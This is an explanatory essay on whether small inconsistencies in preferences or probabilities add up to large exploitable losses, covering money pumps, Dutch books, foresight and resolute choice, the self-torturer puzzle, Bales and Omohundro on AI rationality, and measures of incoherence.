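# Whether small inconsistencies in single decisions add up to large exploitable losses over long horizons

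## Inconsistent preferences, inconsistent probabilities and the question of scale

Decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, firm or machine) should choose, requires the agent's preferences and probabilities to be consistent. Preferences are coherent if a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, accounts for all of them. Probabilities are coherent if they all fit a single probability distribution. The best-known argument for this requirement is that an agent that violates it will accept a series of trades or bets that it finds individually attractive but that together leave it poorer with nothing in return.

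Almost every real agent is slightly inconsistent. Its preferences are slightly cyclic, or its probabilities sum to 1.02 instead of 1. Each such flaw might cost it a cent once, or a cent at every decision for the rest of its life, and the usual argument that inconsistent agents can be exploited does not show which.

### A circle of preferences

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with an example of an academic in 1955 who can choose among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B, because the higher rank outweighs $500, and B to C for the same reason. Between A and C, however, the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank, so the academic prefers C to A. Each preference is easy to sympathise with, but no set of scores can reproduce all three, since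 A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

Suppose the academic holds A. The dean offers C in exchange for A and a $20 bribe, then B for C and another $20, and finally A for B and another $20. The academic accepts each trade and ends up holding A again, but $60 poorer. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with what it had at the start but less money.

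The same circle of preferences can cost far less. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. About to receive a mushroom slice, this person pays a penny to switch to pineapple, then switches for free to onion and back to mushroom, and has lost one penny. The academic's preferences have the same structure, but this loss is 6,000 times smaller because it depends on how much the agent will pay for each swap.

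Gustafsson assumes that an agent who strictly prefers one thing to another would always pay something, perhaps very little, to get it. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that a preference might be real and still too weak to be worth a penny, and asks the reader to imagine a stronger one. That is fair for showing that cyclic preferences are a defect, but it is more of a problem if the question is how much a weak cycle costs, because Yudkowsky sets that case aside. If the smallest coin is a penny and the preference is worth half a penny, the agent won't pay to trade and so loses no money.

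Inconsistent prices do the same damage as circular preferences, and the size of the loss is easy to trace. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. She bought the two oranges at 4 apples each, so she lost 2 apples on the first sale and 1 on the second. Her total loss is the gap between her buying and selling prices, added up over the oranges she traded.

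### An event and its complement

The Dutch book is the equivalent of the money pump for probabilities. It is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned the idea in passing, and to Bruno de Finetti, who defined a person's degree of belief in an event as the price at which that person would buy or sell a bet on it. An agent whose probability for rain is 0.3 will pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and will sell one for the same price.

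The simplest Dutch book needs one event and its complement. In an example from a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent assigns a probability of 0.51 to a statement and also to its negation. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on each for $1.02 in total, and a winning ticket pays $1. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent loses 2 cents. If both probabilities were 0.49, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for 98 cents and collect the dollar.

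The Dutch book theorem covers every violation of the probability axioms, which require that no probability be negative, that a certainty have probability 1, and that the probability that either of two incompatible events occurs equal the sum of their probabilities. If an agent's betting prices break any of these rules, some combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman each proved a converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the rules, no finite combination of bets guarantees a loss. Bets at such prices have an average value of zero under the agent's own probabilities, and a quantity that averages zero cannot be negative in every case.

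### Coherent and wrong

Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. A forecaster might assign 52% to a kind of event that happens half the time, and 48% to its not happening. These probabilities sum to 1, so a bookmaker who sells the forecaster a ticket paying $1 on each outcome, at those prices, collects exactly $1 and pays out exactly $1. No Dutch book is possible, but the forecaster is miscalibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities differ systematically from the actual frequencies.

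Someone who knows the true frequency can profit from that by selling the forecaster a $1 ticket on the event for 52 cents. The forecaster wins 48 cents half the time and loses 52 cents half the time, for an average loss of 2 cents a ticket. The incoherent agent lost the same 2 cents on its pair, but that was a sure loss, one that occurs in every outcome. The forecaster's is an expected loss, which occurs on average and can go unnoticed for a long time if the forecaster is lucky.

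The forecaster loses an average of 2 cents per ticket, but it takes thousands of tickets for that loss to stand out from luck. Over 100 independent tickets, the average loss is $2, the typical swing from luck (the standard deviation) is about $5, and the forecaster comes out ahead about three times in ten. After 625 tickets, the average loss and the typical swing are both $12.50. After 10,000 tickets, the average loss is $200, the typical swing is $50, and the chance of still being ahead is about 3 in 100,000.

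A bookmaker can make a Dutch book from the agent's prices alone, without knowing anything about the event, but an opponent must know which side to take to profit from the miscalibrated forecaster. An opponent who picked sides by coin flip would buy tickets at 52 cents as often as sell them, and would gain nothing on average. This is why Gustafsson holds that losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality, and counts a money pump as evidence against an agent's preferences only if the agent knows in advance the whole series of offers it will face. Yudkowsky makes the related point that, in real markets, a well-informed stranger's eagerness to sell is evidence that the price is too high. A coherent forecaster can respond by lowering the 52%, or stop trading.

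### Whether, and how much

From the classical theorems one learns whether an agent is open to a sure loss. One does not learn how large the loss is, and on a literal reading the theorems make every violation equally bad. The recipe for the Dutch book works at any stake. With $1 tickets, the agent whose probabilities sum to 1.02 loses 2 cents; with million-dollar tickets, it loses $20,000. An agent whose probabilities sum to 1.0001 would lose the same $20,000 if the bookmaker could raise the stake two-hundredfold. Until somebody fixes the stakes and the number of bets, the size of the loss has no definite answer. (A later section takes up ways of fixing them that allow comparison between agents.)

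An agent's exploitability is the most that an opponent who knows its behaviour could take from it under stated rules of trade. For an agent that assigns probability 0.51 both to an event and to its negation, exploitability is 2 cents if the rules allow one pair of $1 tickets and $20 if they allow a thousand pairs. It may be zero if the agent can refuse a bet.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows how small the guaranteed loss can be compared with the sums at stake. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both, since the second choice is the first one with a coin flip in front of it. Yudkowsky's exploiter offers the second choice with a switch set to the $1 million gamble, and the subject pays a penny to move it. If the coin flip lets the game continue, the subject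 faces the first choice, now prefers the certain million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. The exploiter has made two cents. This shows that the preferences are inconsistent, but the harm is negligible unless the exploiter can charge much more or come back many times.

Real agents also cannot expect to remove every violation. Under versions of the probability axioms that require certainty about all logical truths, an agent that gives 50% to a difficult theorem it cannot prove is incoherent if the theorem is true, though 50% may still be a sensible estimate. According to the main entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bookmaker might need to know some very complicated logical truth to exploit such an agent, in which case the agent loses to superior knowledge, much as the miscalibrated forecaster does. Yudkowsky also grants that perfect coherence is usually impossible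 to compute in complicated problems. The agents that matter in practice are therefore all incoherent to varying degrees.

### Loss as a function of epsilon and T

Let epsilon (ε) be the size of the inconsistency or error in one decision, in money or in probability. For the agents with the tickets, ε is 2 cents on the dollar. For someone with cyclic preferences, it is the amount they will pay to trade their way around the cycle. Let the horizon T be the number of successive decisions or trades over which we count losses. The total loss is a function of ε and T, and the shape of that function determines whether small inconsistencies add up to large losses.

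| Shape | Total loss after T decisions | A way it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Zero below a threshold | Nothing, if ε is smaller than the cost of a trade | Fees, effort or the smallest coin exceed the gain |
| Fixed cap | Never more than some amount K, however large T is | The agent stops trading, or the opportunities run out |
| Slower than T | For instance ε√T | The agent corrects itself as it goes |
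| In proportion to T | εT | The same leak recurs at every decision |
| Faster than T | For instance εT²/2 | A mistake also worsens every decision after it |
| Exponential decay of wealth | A share (1 − ε)^T of the wealth remains | Each round costs a fixed share of what is left |

For a small ε, these shapes look similar at first but diverge widely later. With a defect of 1 cent and 10,000 decisions, growth in proportion to T gives a loss of $100, while ε√T gives $1. Under exponential decay, an agent with $1,000 that loses 1% of its remaining wealth each round is down only $10 after the first round, but has about $366 left after 100 rounds and about 4 cents after 1,000.

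An agent's losses can also grow steadily at first and then level off. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a pump that takes three pence a cycle until the victim's wallet is empty. If the wallet holds £10, the loss grows in proportion to the number of cycles for 333 cycles and then stops. Mathematically, this is a fixed cap, but a cap helps the agent only if it is small relative to what the agent owns. The textbook also warns that this simple pump has a serious flaw, and the next section covers what can stop it.

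### Why the size matters to the dispute

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems able to improve themselves will strive to approximate rational economic behaviour. He explained the mechanism in a talk on that paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He defined a system as exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit according to its own values. This can happen without an opponent, as when an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Opponents have an incentive to look for irrationalities and profit from them, and natural selection works on animals in a similar way. But markets and evolution create pressure to fix only those weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting. Omohundro thought a self-improving AI would examine its own structure and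 consider all its possible vulnerabilities.

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that if an agent's choices can't be viewed as following consistent probabilities and utilities, the agent must be visibly giving up things it wants. He gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible from a fixed budget, and who can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If the administrator buys the liver while ten such machines go unbought, he forgoes 29 lives, even though no one is betting against him. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently advanced AI to look at least approximately coherent to human observers, because any remaining circles in its behaviour would be too hard for them to detect.

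Critics reply that violating the probability axioms does not guarantee an actual loss. The agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and can refuse the bets if it does. The same bets with the sides reversed would guarantee the agent a gain, though an opponent trying to win would offer them only by mistake. According to Harris's summary of his paper, Adam Bales goes further and denies both that AI systems will avoid exploitation and that avoiding it would mean maximising expected utility.

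Omohundro predicted that an AI will have an incentive to eliminate its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", so his prediction depends on how the total loss grows with the number of trades, T. Suppose an agent loses 2 cents on its first trade and could repair the flaw for $1,000. If the total loss grows in proportion to T, the repair pays for itself after 50,000 trades, which an automated trader might make in a day. If the loss grows as 2 cents times √T, the repair takes 2.5 billion trades to pay for itself. If the loss can never exceed $100, the agent is better off leaving the flaw alone.

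## Repeating a money pump, and what stops it

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the dean takes $60 from the academic in one round and has no reason to stop. If the price stays at $20 per trade however much the academic has already paid, the loss after T trades is $20 × T, and 250 trades use up the academic's $5,000 annual salary.

An agent might instead pay a fixed share of whatever it still has. If it gives up 0.1% of its wealth at every trade, it keeps a fraction 0.999^T after T trades. Its wealth halves after about 693 trades, which is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by 0.001. Two agents who each start with $100,000 and pay $100 for the first trade soon end up in different places:

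| Trades | Wealth left if the agent pays $100 every time | Wealth left if it pays 0.1% of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $90,000 | $90,479 |
| 693 | $30,700 | $49,990 |
| 1,000 | $0 | $36,770 |
| 5,000 | $0 | $672 |

The agent that pays a share of its wealth on each trade never runs out of money, but the exploiter earns less from each trade than from the one before. After 5,000 trades, a swap brings in 67 cents.

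Trades also cost the exploiter time, paperwork or fees. If each trade costs the exploiter an amount c and the agent pays ε, the exploiter earns ε − c, so the pump is worthless once c is larger than ε. An agent that will pay 2 cents for a swap is safe from anyone whose trades cost 3 cents, however many trades are possible. The agent that pays 0.1% of its wealth is protected only when its wealth is low enough. If a trade costs the exploiter 10 cents, pumping is profitable only while the agent has more than $100, so an agent that starts with $80 loses nothing. An agent that starts with $100,000 reaches the $100 floor after about 6,900 trades, by which time it has lost $99,900.

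Finding a victim costs money too. If the exploiter spends $50 to discover that someone has cyclic preferences and then makes 1 cent per trade, it needs 5,000 trades to break even, so an agent that will only ever make a few hundred trades isn't worth exploiting.

### What a loss without limit needs

The loss can grow for ever only if the offers keep coming. The dean can keep making offers with just three contracts, because each one he hands over comes back to him at the next trade. Someone can pump the pizza eater from the previous section only until the slice goes cold.

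The victim must also have money left to lose. Savings limit the total loss, but an income raises that limit every payday. A dean who has emptied the academic's bank account can still take up to $5,000 a year, so the loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of years.

The pump also keeps running only if the academic's preferences stay the same as the academic gets poorer. After a few hundred payments, $500 of salary may matter more to the academic than a higher rank. The academic would then rank the contracts by salary alone, preferring C to B and B to A. That ranking isn't circular, so the pump would stop with the academic holding the assistant professorship.

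Finally, the agent has to treat the thousandth offer exactly as it treated the first. Gustafsson calls this myopic choice, meaning that the agent assesses each choice as if it were the only one it would make. Most of the philosophical dispute about money pumps concerns this assumption, since an agent could instead look ahead, stick to a plan, remember what it has already paid, or stop trading.

### Seeing the series in advance

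The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent that knows the whole series of offers can foresee the outcome. The usual method is backward induction. The agent works out what it would choose at the last offer, takes that choice as given when considering the offer before it, and continues back to the first offer.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, apply this to an agent that starts with A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The exploiter offers C, then B, then A again for a small payment, and stops at the first refusal. The agent would accept the last offer, because it prefers A to B by more than the payment. Accepting B would therefore leave it with A minus the payment, and it would rather keep C. So it accepts the first trade, refuses the second and ends up with C, which it prefers to A.

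A longer series doesn't help this exploiter. If the agent knows how many offers are coming and a refusal ends the trading, the same reasoning leads it to make one trade when the number of offers is odd and none when it is even. This eliminates the loss that grew in proportion to T.

But that depends on the exploiter giving up when the agent refuses. In Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the exploiter repeats any refused offer, over a fixed number of rounds. The agent would accept any offer in the last round, because each offer is for something it prefers to what it holds. Refusing earlier would therefore only leave it one step further back in the circle at the end, and it prefers to be one step further on. With three rounds, it makes all three trades and pays to end up where it started. The same reasoning holds for any number of rounds, so an agent that will pay ε for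 each step loses εT over T rounds, even though it foresees the loss.

Critics of backward induction reply that, to decide whether to refuse the first offer, the agent must predict what it would do afterwards. If refusing is irrational, the agent must assume that it would go back to choosing rationally after an irrational act. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz grant that this assumption is doubtful, since one irrational choice might lead to others. If the agent expects to choose irrationally later, the prediction that forces it into the pump no longer holds.

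Their own pump avoids the problem by putting the payment first. The agent holds A, and the exploiter offers to let it pay a small sum to keep A and end the dealing. If the agent refuses, it can swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, it can swap A for C. The agent would take C at the last offer. Since it knows this and prefers B to C, it would take B at the second. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with B, and the agent prefers A minus the payment to B, so it pays at once to keep A, which it could have kept for free. Accepting any offer ends the dealing, so the agent needs to trust its own judgement only at points it could reach by choosing rationally.

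A longer version costs the agent more than $1 million. Suppose that however much the agent has paid, it will always pay 1 cent more to move one step round the circle. The last offer is C for 1 cent, the one before it is B for 2 cents, the one before that is A for 3 cents, and so on back to the first offer, which is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning as before, the agent accepts the first offer. There are 100,000,002 offers in this series and each adds 1 cent to the price, so the loss is still ε × T, but T now counts the offers that the agent could face, and the agent makes only one trade.

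This weakens the protection that trading costs provide. If each trade carries a 5-cent fee and the agent will pay only 1 cent for a step, the ordinary pump doesn't work. In the upfront version, the exploiter can absorb the fee by cutting every price by 5 cents. The exploiter would then have to pay the agent to take the last few offers, but this never happens because the agent accepts the first one. With 1,000 offers, the exploiter collects $10 less a single 5-cent fee.

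To lose the million dollars, the agent must have that much and care as much about one step round the circle when nearly ruined as when rich. The agent must also believe that the exploiter would go through with the whole series, which would take more than three years at one offer a second. Gustafsson doesn't claim that any of this is likely, so the figure isn't a forecast. He holds that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations they happen to meet. The probability of meeting a money pump is therefore irrelevant to his argument, though it greatly affects how much someone should expect to lose.

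An endless series raises a different difficulty, because backward induction has no last offer to start from. Gustafsson considers someone with the ordinary preference for more money over less. An exploiter offers this person an endless series of trades, each of which adds a little money, but anyone who never stops must return it all and pay extra. Each trade looks good, but accepting every one leads to a loss. Gustafsson argues that an agent with foresight can't be rationally required to accept them all, because it would then know that the first trade leads to the loss and would refuse it. The agent still has to give up a sure gain at some point, so coherent preferences don't guarantee the best result in an infinite series either.

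### Holding to a plan, remembering and refusing

An agent can also decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this approach, which he called resolute choice. An agent with cyclic preferences that does this keeps A in every pump described so far and pays nothing.

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how resolute choice could work and rejects all of them as replies to the money-pump argument. On one account, the agent sticks to the plan although it would now prefer to depart from it, which he considers irrational because the agent is choosing against its own preference. On another, the agent changes its preferences to suit the plan. Gustafsson thinks this supports his argument, because an agent that has to drop its cyclic preferences to escape exploitation has conceded that something was wrong with them. A more promising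 account gives the agent a preference for keeping to its plans, or for not being pumped. He replies that once the agent has passed up the chance to keep A for free, that chance is a sunk cost, and a rational agent has no reason to care about it.

These objections concern whether a resolute agent is rational, not whether it loses money. An academic who has sworn never to trade contracts with the dean keeps the $60 whether or not the oath is rational. How much an inconsistent agent will lose depends on whether it can actually keep to its plans, which is a fact about the agent rather than about the theory of rationality.

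Memory works in a similar way. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the formal arguments rule out agents whose choices depend on what happened earlier. It calls this restriction severe and unrealistic, but doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are acceptable. Gustafsson explicitly assumes that the right choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still get from there.

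Most people would notice the dean coming round again. If the academic stops after k rounds, the loss is $60 × k, however many more offers the dean would like to make. The cap depends on how quickly the academic notices. At $60 a round, that might take one or two rounds. An agent that loses a cent at a time among thousands of legitimate trades may need careful records to notice at all. (A later section covers agents that adjust their prices after each loss by a fixed rule, and another covers experiments in which researchers tried to pump people.)

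Refusing to deal has the same weakness as noticing, because it works against one exploiter at a time. Once somebody has found the circle, others can use it too, and the total loss grows with the number of exploiters. If a thousand exploiters each take $1 in a year from someone who never deals with the same one twice, that person loses $1,000, and no single loss is large enough to cause alarm. Competition would help a little, because rival exploiters would undercut one another until the price of a swap fell to about c, what a trade costs them. The agent would then lose about c on each trade instead of ε, and the exploiters would make little or no profit.

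A general rule protects the academic better than distrust of particular deans. If the academic concludes from losing the first $60 that any offer to swap jobs for a bribe is a bad idea, the number of deans no longer matters. But an academic who follows that rule is no longer acting on the cyclic preferences.

### Small steps with nobody on the other side

All of these defences assume an exploiter whom the agent can foresee, remember or refuse. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990, reprinted in a 1994 collection of his work) described a person who ends up badly off without any exploiter.

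Someone agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference. At the start of each week he may try out different settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He then either stays at that setting or advances by one and gets $10,000. Once he advances, he may never go back.

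Every week he has the same reason to advance, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. If he always does so, he reaches the top setting after 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, with $10 million and in so much pain that he would gladly give up the fortune to return to 0. Nobody has tricked him, and he knew the terms from the start. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences form a cycle of 1,001 settings.

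The early steps leave him better off, unlike those of a money pump. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pain at setting n is as bad for him as losing $20 × n². At setting 250 he is $1.25 million better off than when he began. At setting 500 the pain cancels out the money. At setting 1,000 he is $10 million worse off, and the last step alone paid him $10,000 for added pain as bad as losing nearly $40,000. Someone who looked only at the first five years would have concluded that taking the steps was a good policy.

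Quinn thought most people are in a similar position. He compares the case with one more bite of food, one more puff of smoke and one more moment of idleness, in a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013). White (2017) introduces the puzzle with a daily doughnut. Each doughnut brings definite pleasure and negligible harm, but a long run of them isn't worth the pleasure.

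One reply is that there is no puzzle, because some of the steps must be bad. If 1,000 steps cause more harm than $10 million can make up for, the average step causes more than $10,000 of harm, so at least one step wasn't worth taking. This assumes that the harm of the series is the sum of the harms of its steps. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the value of a series has to be the sum of the values of its steps.

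They also discuss a reply by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who question whether neighbouring settings feel the same to the wearer. Suppose he tries the settings many times in random order and describes each one in words. At one setting he might say "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time, and at the next setting 96% and 4%. Since the top and bottom of the dial feel very different, the frequencies have to change somewhere in between. Arntzenius and McCarthy conclude that he should expect slightly more pain from each such step, and that at some point the money no longer makes up for it.

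The difference is real but hard to find. With those percentages, he would need to give about 33,000 reports at each setting before the gap was twice the typical effect of chance. Gustafsson gives a quicker test in an example about sugar in coffee. Someone can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. That person can distinguish one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps don't. The wearer could likewise find the difference by comparing each new setting with 0, or with some much higher setting, instead of with the previous one.

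Tenenbaum and Raffman find the statistical reply unsatisfying because the wearer might care only about how he feels now, not about how often he would use certain words. They add a case with no hidden tipping point, in which each cigarette has the same tiny, independent chance of causing cancer. A smoker thinks that one more cigarette is worth the risk but that a lifetime of smoking is not.

If each of the smoker's cigarettes had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer, an invented figure, smoking 20 a day for 40 years would mean 292,000 cigarettes and a 95% chance of cancer. An expected-utility maximiser who thinks the pleasure of one cigarette outweighs its risk has to accept all 292,000, because the total pleasure grows in proportion to the number smoked while the total risk grows more slowly. A smoker who wants one cigarette but not a lifetime of them therefore violates expected utility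 theory, but Tenenbaum and Raffman think these preferences are ordinary and not obviously irrational.

Their own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as staying healthy, which have no definite point of completion. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that such cases give no reason to revise the theory of rational choice if they are only versions of the paradox of the heap. (Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, although removing all of them does.) Quinn's more practical answer was that the self-torturer should pick an acceptable stopping point and hold to it, even though he would prefer to take one more step when he gets there.

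Counting a harm as zero because it is too small to notice is itself one of the small errors to be added up. The self-torturer does this with the pain of each step, and his mistake at any one step is at most a small fraction of the total harm. Avoiding exploiters doesn't protect him. If someone did offer to return him to 0 for his whole fortune and a little more, he would accept, and the case would become an ordinary money pump in which each cycle takes 19 years.

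### Avoiding exploitation without maximising expected utility

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) argues against the view, held by some writers on AI, that an agent that avoids every sure loss must behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Bales divides the argument for this view into three claims and rejects each: that exploiters can pump any agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory, that advanced AI systems will avoid being pumped, and that knowing this would help to predict their behaviour.

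Bales disputes the first claim using an axiom called continuity. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires them to give up B for A at some small enough risk of C. Gustafsson's example of a violation is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second candy bar. This person will pay a penny to remove a risk of death, whether it is 1% or one in a trillion. Gustafsson calls this almost a money pump, and Bales points out that it involves no guaranteed loss, since the person gets a lower risk of death for the penny.

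After a million payments, the person has spent $10,000 to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. The cost grows in proportion to T, but each payment is worth making by the person's own preferences. An agent could therefore avoid all sure losses over any number of decisions and still fail to maximise expected utility.

On the second claim, Bales argues that avoiding exploitation has drawbacks as well as benefits. Company boards decide by majority vote, although majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Boards keep voting this way in a harsh commercial environment, presumably because few people exploit the cycles or because voting has other advantages. He also notes that immunity to money pumps does not protect against fraud, threats or a better-informed trader, so a determined opponent can use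 another method.

A one-off repair can be worthwhile over a long run of decisions, but exact calculation of expected utility takes computing effort at every decision. Bales cites work showing that it becomes intractable when the agent describes the world in fine detail. If careful calculation costs 3 cents a decision and prevents a loss of 2 cents, the agent ends up 1 cent worse off per decision, however many decisions it makes.

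Replacing the preferences has a recurring cost too. Bales imagines an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that designs a successor without this cycle. The successor must give up one of the three preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, and each payment will buy what the original system considers the worse option.

His objection to the third claim doesn't depend on T. Someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. This looks like a money pump, but a utility function that values bananas most at the first trade, carrots most at the second and apples most at the third explains all three trades, though the person has still lost three pennies. One can write such a function just as easily for a million trades. Unless there are limits on which utility functions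 count, saying that an agent maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour.

Bales ends with a weaker claim that he finds more plausible, which is that pressure to avoid exploitation will push advanced systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often and in which someone is likely to exploit them. His prediction therefore depends partly on how many decisions a system makes.

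### Agents that cannot compare

Another way to violate expected utility theory is to have no preference between two things and yet not be indifferent between them. For example, someone may be unable to decide between an apple and an orange. If they were indifferent, adding a cent to the apple would make them prefer the apple. If they still have no preference after the cent is added, they have what philosophers call a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

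Gaps allow a kind of money pump. An agent holds an apple, and an exploiter offers an orange for it. The agent has no preference against the swap and may accept. The exploiter then offers the apple back for the orange and 1 cent. The agent has no preference against that either, and if it accepts, it has paid a cent to get its own apple back. But it could just as well refuse either offer and lose nothing. Gustafsson calls such a scheme non-forcing and thinks it an implausible way to make money, since the exploiter may end up only swapping an orange for an apple.

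Losses from even an unreliable money pump add up over many rounds. If the agent flips a coin whenever it can't compare two options, it accepts both offers a quarter of the time and loses a quarter of a cent per round on average. If the fruits swap roles whenever the agent ends a round with the orange, it loses about $25 over 10,000 rounds. It can't win the money back, because no round leaves it with more than it had.

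Elliott Thornley, a philosopher whose argument Bales discusses, holds that money pumps don't show that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has traded its apple for an orange then won't pay a cent to get the apple back, because an apple minus a cent is worse than the apple it gave up. It keeps the orange and loses nothing.

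This policy is more than another version of resolute choice because the agent never has to act against a preference. Suppose that its strict preferences contain no circles and are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that it knows which offers are coming. It will give up the apple only if at least one of the later outcomes is no worse than the apple, and the policy then requires it to take such an outcome. It cannot strictly prefer a forbidden outcome to the permitted one. Forbidden outcomes are worse than the apple, so the permitted outcome would then also be worse than the apple, which contradicts its being no worse. An agent with cyclic preferences has no such guarantee, because its plan to keep A can require it to refuse something it strictly prefers.

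Gustafsson replies with a pump that forces an agent with gaps in its preferences to pay if it is cautious about what it might choose later. He adds that an exploiter could extend it backwards into a ruinous version, as with the upfront pump. The argument has to assume that options the agent has already given up don't matter to its present choice. He defends this by asking what would be irrational about departing from the policy at the last step, when the agent doesn't prefer following it and the apple is out of reach. Bales suspects that the argument for complete preferences succeeds for his own purpose, which is to model how AI systems behave rather than how they make decisions internally.

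If the agent follows Thornley's policy, its loss is zero for any T, provided that it remembers what it has turned down. An agent that has forgotten turning down an apple has no reason to refuse an apple minus a cent, so an exploiter can take a cent after each lapse, and the loss grows with the number of lapses. If the agent's memory is wiped after every 100 decisions, 10,000 decisions could cost it about $1, while a cyclic agent that pays a cent each time would lose $100.

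## How much a given degree of incoherence is worth

The same inconsistency can cost an agent 2 cents or $20,000 depending on the stakes, so the loss alone doesn't measure how inconsistent the agent is. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets that produce it. Doubling every bet doubles both numbers, so the ratio stays the same. They define the agent's rate of incoherence as the highest ratio that an exploiter can reach.

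### Dividing the loss by the size of the bets

Schervish and colleagues consider three ways to measure the size of a bet: the most the agent could lose (the agent's escrow), the most the exploiter could lose (the exploiter's escrow), and the face value of the ticket. They call the agent the bookie, who posts the prices, and the exploiter the gambler. If the agent pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 or nothing, the agent could lose 60 cents and the exploiter 40 cents, which add up to the face value. The size of a set of bets can be the sum of the individual sizes or the largest of them.

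In their example, the agent will pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on an event and 60 cents for one on its complement. The exploiter sells it both for $1.20, pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents. The stakes needn't match, since the exploiter gains for certain as long as the larger is less than 1.5 times the smaller, but equal stakes give the best rate. The same 20 cents then produces six different rates:

| Size of one bet | Loss divided by the sum of the sizes | Loss divided by the largest size |
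|---|---|---|
| Face value | 0.20 / 2.00 = 0.10 | 0.20 / 1.00 = 0.20 |
| Agent's escrow | 0.20 / 1.20 = 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33 |
| Exploiter's escrow | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50 |

The relevant rate depends on whether we are measuring the agent's loss or the exploiter's return. The agent spends $1.20 on the tickets and loses a sixth of it, which bears on how fast it will go broke. The exploiter has to set aside 80 cents to cover possible losses and earns 25% on it, which bears on whether the scheme is worthwhile.

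The divisor also affects which bets the exploiter should choose. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, discuss an agent that prices tickets on three events, exactly one of which will happen, at 60, 70 and 20 cents. An exploiter who sells all three gains 50 cents for certain with $1.50 at risk, a return of 1/3. Selling only the 60-cent and 70-cent tickets gains at least 30 cents with 70 cents at risk, a return of 3/7. But per dollar of face value, selling all three is better (0.167 against 0.15).

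The escrow measures break down when an agent misprices a certainty. Suppose it pays $1.01 for a ticket that is sure to pay $1. The most it can lose is 1 cent, and it is sure to lose that, so its rate of loss is 100% of its escrow. The rate would still be 100% if it had paid $5. The exploiter can't lose anything, so its escrow is zero and the rate measured against it is undefined. Measured against the ticket's face value, the rate is 1% and rises with the overpayment.

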